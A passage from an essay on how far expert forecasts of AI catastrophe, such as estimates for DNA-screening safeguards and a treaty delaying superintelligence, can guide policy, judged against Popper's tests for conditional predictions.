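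Abaluck would score his AI evaluators on frequent events, such as model release dates, test scores and security failures short of disaster. In his analysis of ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions for AI, the best models now forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters. A good record on frequent events would be only weak evidence that an evaluator can predict an epidemic that kills a million people, because such epidemics may have different causes from ordinary failures.

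The effects of small policies are easier to measure. A safety institute could place a thousand test orders for dangerous DNA with companies that screen orders and companies that don't, and count how many each group fills. A government introducing mandatory screening could phase it in across companies in random order over a year, and compare the companies already covered with those not yet covered. It could also choose which data centres to inspect by lottery. These lotteries would be acceptable because the stakes in each case are small, and they would make it possible to measure the effect of each policy separately from other influences.

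Comparing countries can answer only some questions. If one country screens DNA orders and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can see where criminals go to buy. But a catastrophe caused by a model made in California may reach Europe whatever the rules there. Countries that regulate also differ in other ways from those that don't. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided this problem in their study of American shoppers by comparing neighbouring places, but nobody can do that with a global treaty, because it would apply everywhere.

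There is very little evidence of how accurate conditional forecasts about AI are, and the best comes from a randomised experiment. In August 2025 the organisation Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about a trial of how much access to large language models improves people's laboratory skills. The institute asked superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology to predict the results. Its report *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the superforecasters were more accurate.

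The trial tested a technological prediction in Popper's full sense. The organisers brought about the prediction's condition themselves, and because they gave access at random, the people who received it had no special advantage beforehand. The result could also have contradicted the forecasts. If virus experts did worse than generalists on a question about laboratory work, that is a reason to be careful with their medians in the biological study.

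The trial did not test whether greater laboratory skill leads to epidemics. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a repeat of the study found that AI made people five times better at laboratory work, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely. In the earlier study, a high score on a written test had been enough to multiply the median expert's estimate by five. The two studies used different people and questions, but a fivefold gain in real skill ought to be more worrying than a test score. The forecasts also moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial and one another's answers, which shows that they were listening to each other but not necessarily that they were right.

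### How far the estimates can guide a choice

The estimate for biological safeguards does fairly well on the four tests drawn from Popper's remarks, which concern action, evidence, contrary results and scale. A government can require DNA companies to screen orders, and inspectors can check that they do. People can test hundreds of times whether screening stops dangerous orders. If test orders kept getting through, there would be reason to doubt the forecast of 0.4 per cent long before any epidemic. The rule is also easy to change. But nobody has tested how large an effect screening would have on epidemics, since that depends on how many people want to cause one and whether screening would stop them.

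Kokotajlo's 15 per cent is further from what Popper meant by a conditional prediction. A president can sign an agreement but can't make China keep it. No two powers have ever agreed to delay superintelligence, so there are no earlier cases to learn from. A good outcome wouldn't confirm the figure and a catastrophe wouldn't refute it, because 15 per cent is compatible with both. The figure also depends on what researchers would discover during the extra years, and on whether companies would find ways round the rules once they had read the plan. The plan is at least meant to be reversible.

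The panel's estimates of 2 and 10 per cent do not guide action in Popper's sense, because nobody can simply choose slow progress. They may still persuade a government that AI risk deserves its attention.

There is a good case for using such numbers anyway. Ministers have to decide, and a minister who ignores an estimate will act on a private one that nobody can criticise. A pair of numbers also shows where people disagree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and much less because of how soon they expected it to arrive. Some choices also remain sensible when the estimates are far off. If safeguards prevent only a tenth of the deaths that the experts' medians imply, they still save 85 lives a year on average, and screening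 might well be worth its cost.

The case against these estimates is that they resemble the engineer's warning about the boiler but lack its evidence. She bases her figure on boilers that have burst, whereas the 15 per cent is one well-informed man's judgement about a treaty that doesn't exist, and other informed people, such as Soares, would give a very different figure. No tested regularity connects treaties to the survival of humanity. Most participants in the biological study were wrong by at least five years about when AI would match the virologists, which is the part of the study that has been checked against events. A minister who hears "15 per cent" may take it for a measurement and stop looking for the weak step in the argument.

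Both cases seem right, but for different uses of the estimates. The estimates are good enough to show that an inexpensive, reversible safeguard is worth trying, because that conclusion barely depends on their size. They can't justify a choice that would change if 15 per cent should have been 40.

A forecaster could make the treaty estimate more like the biological one by stating which parts people could test before signing. The case for Plan A depends on verification, and the plan's supporters claim that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Two countries could each declare a few data centres and let the other's inspectors estimate the computing power inside, while officials who know the true figures check the estimates. If the inspectors were often wrong, everyone would have a reason to raise the 15 per cent before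 anything depended on it.
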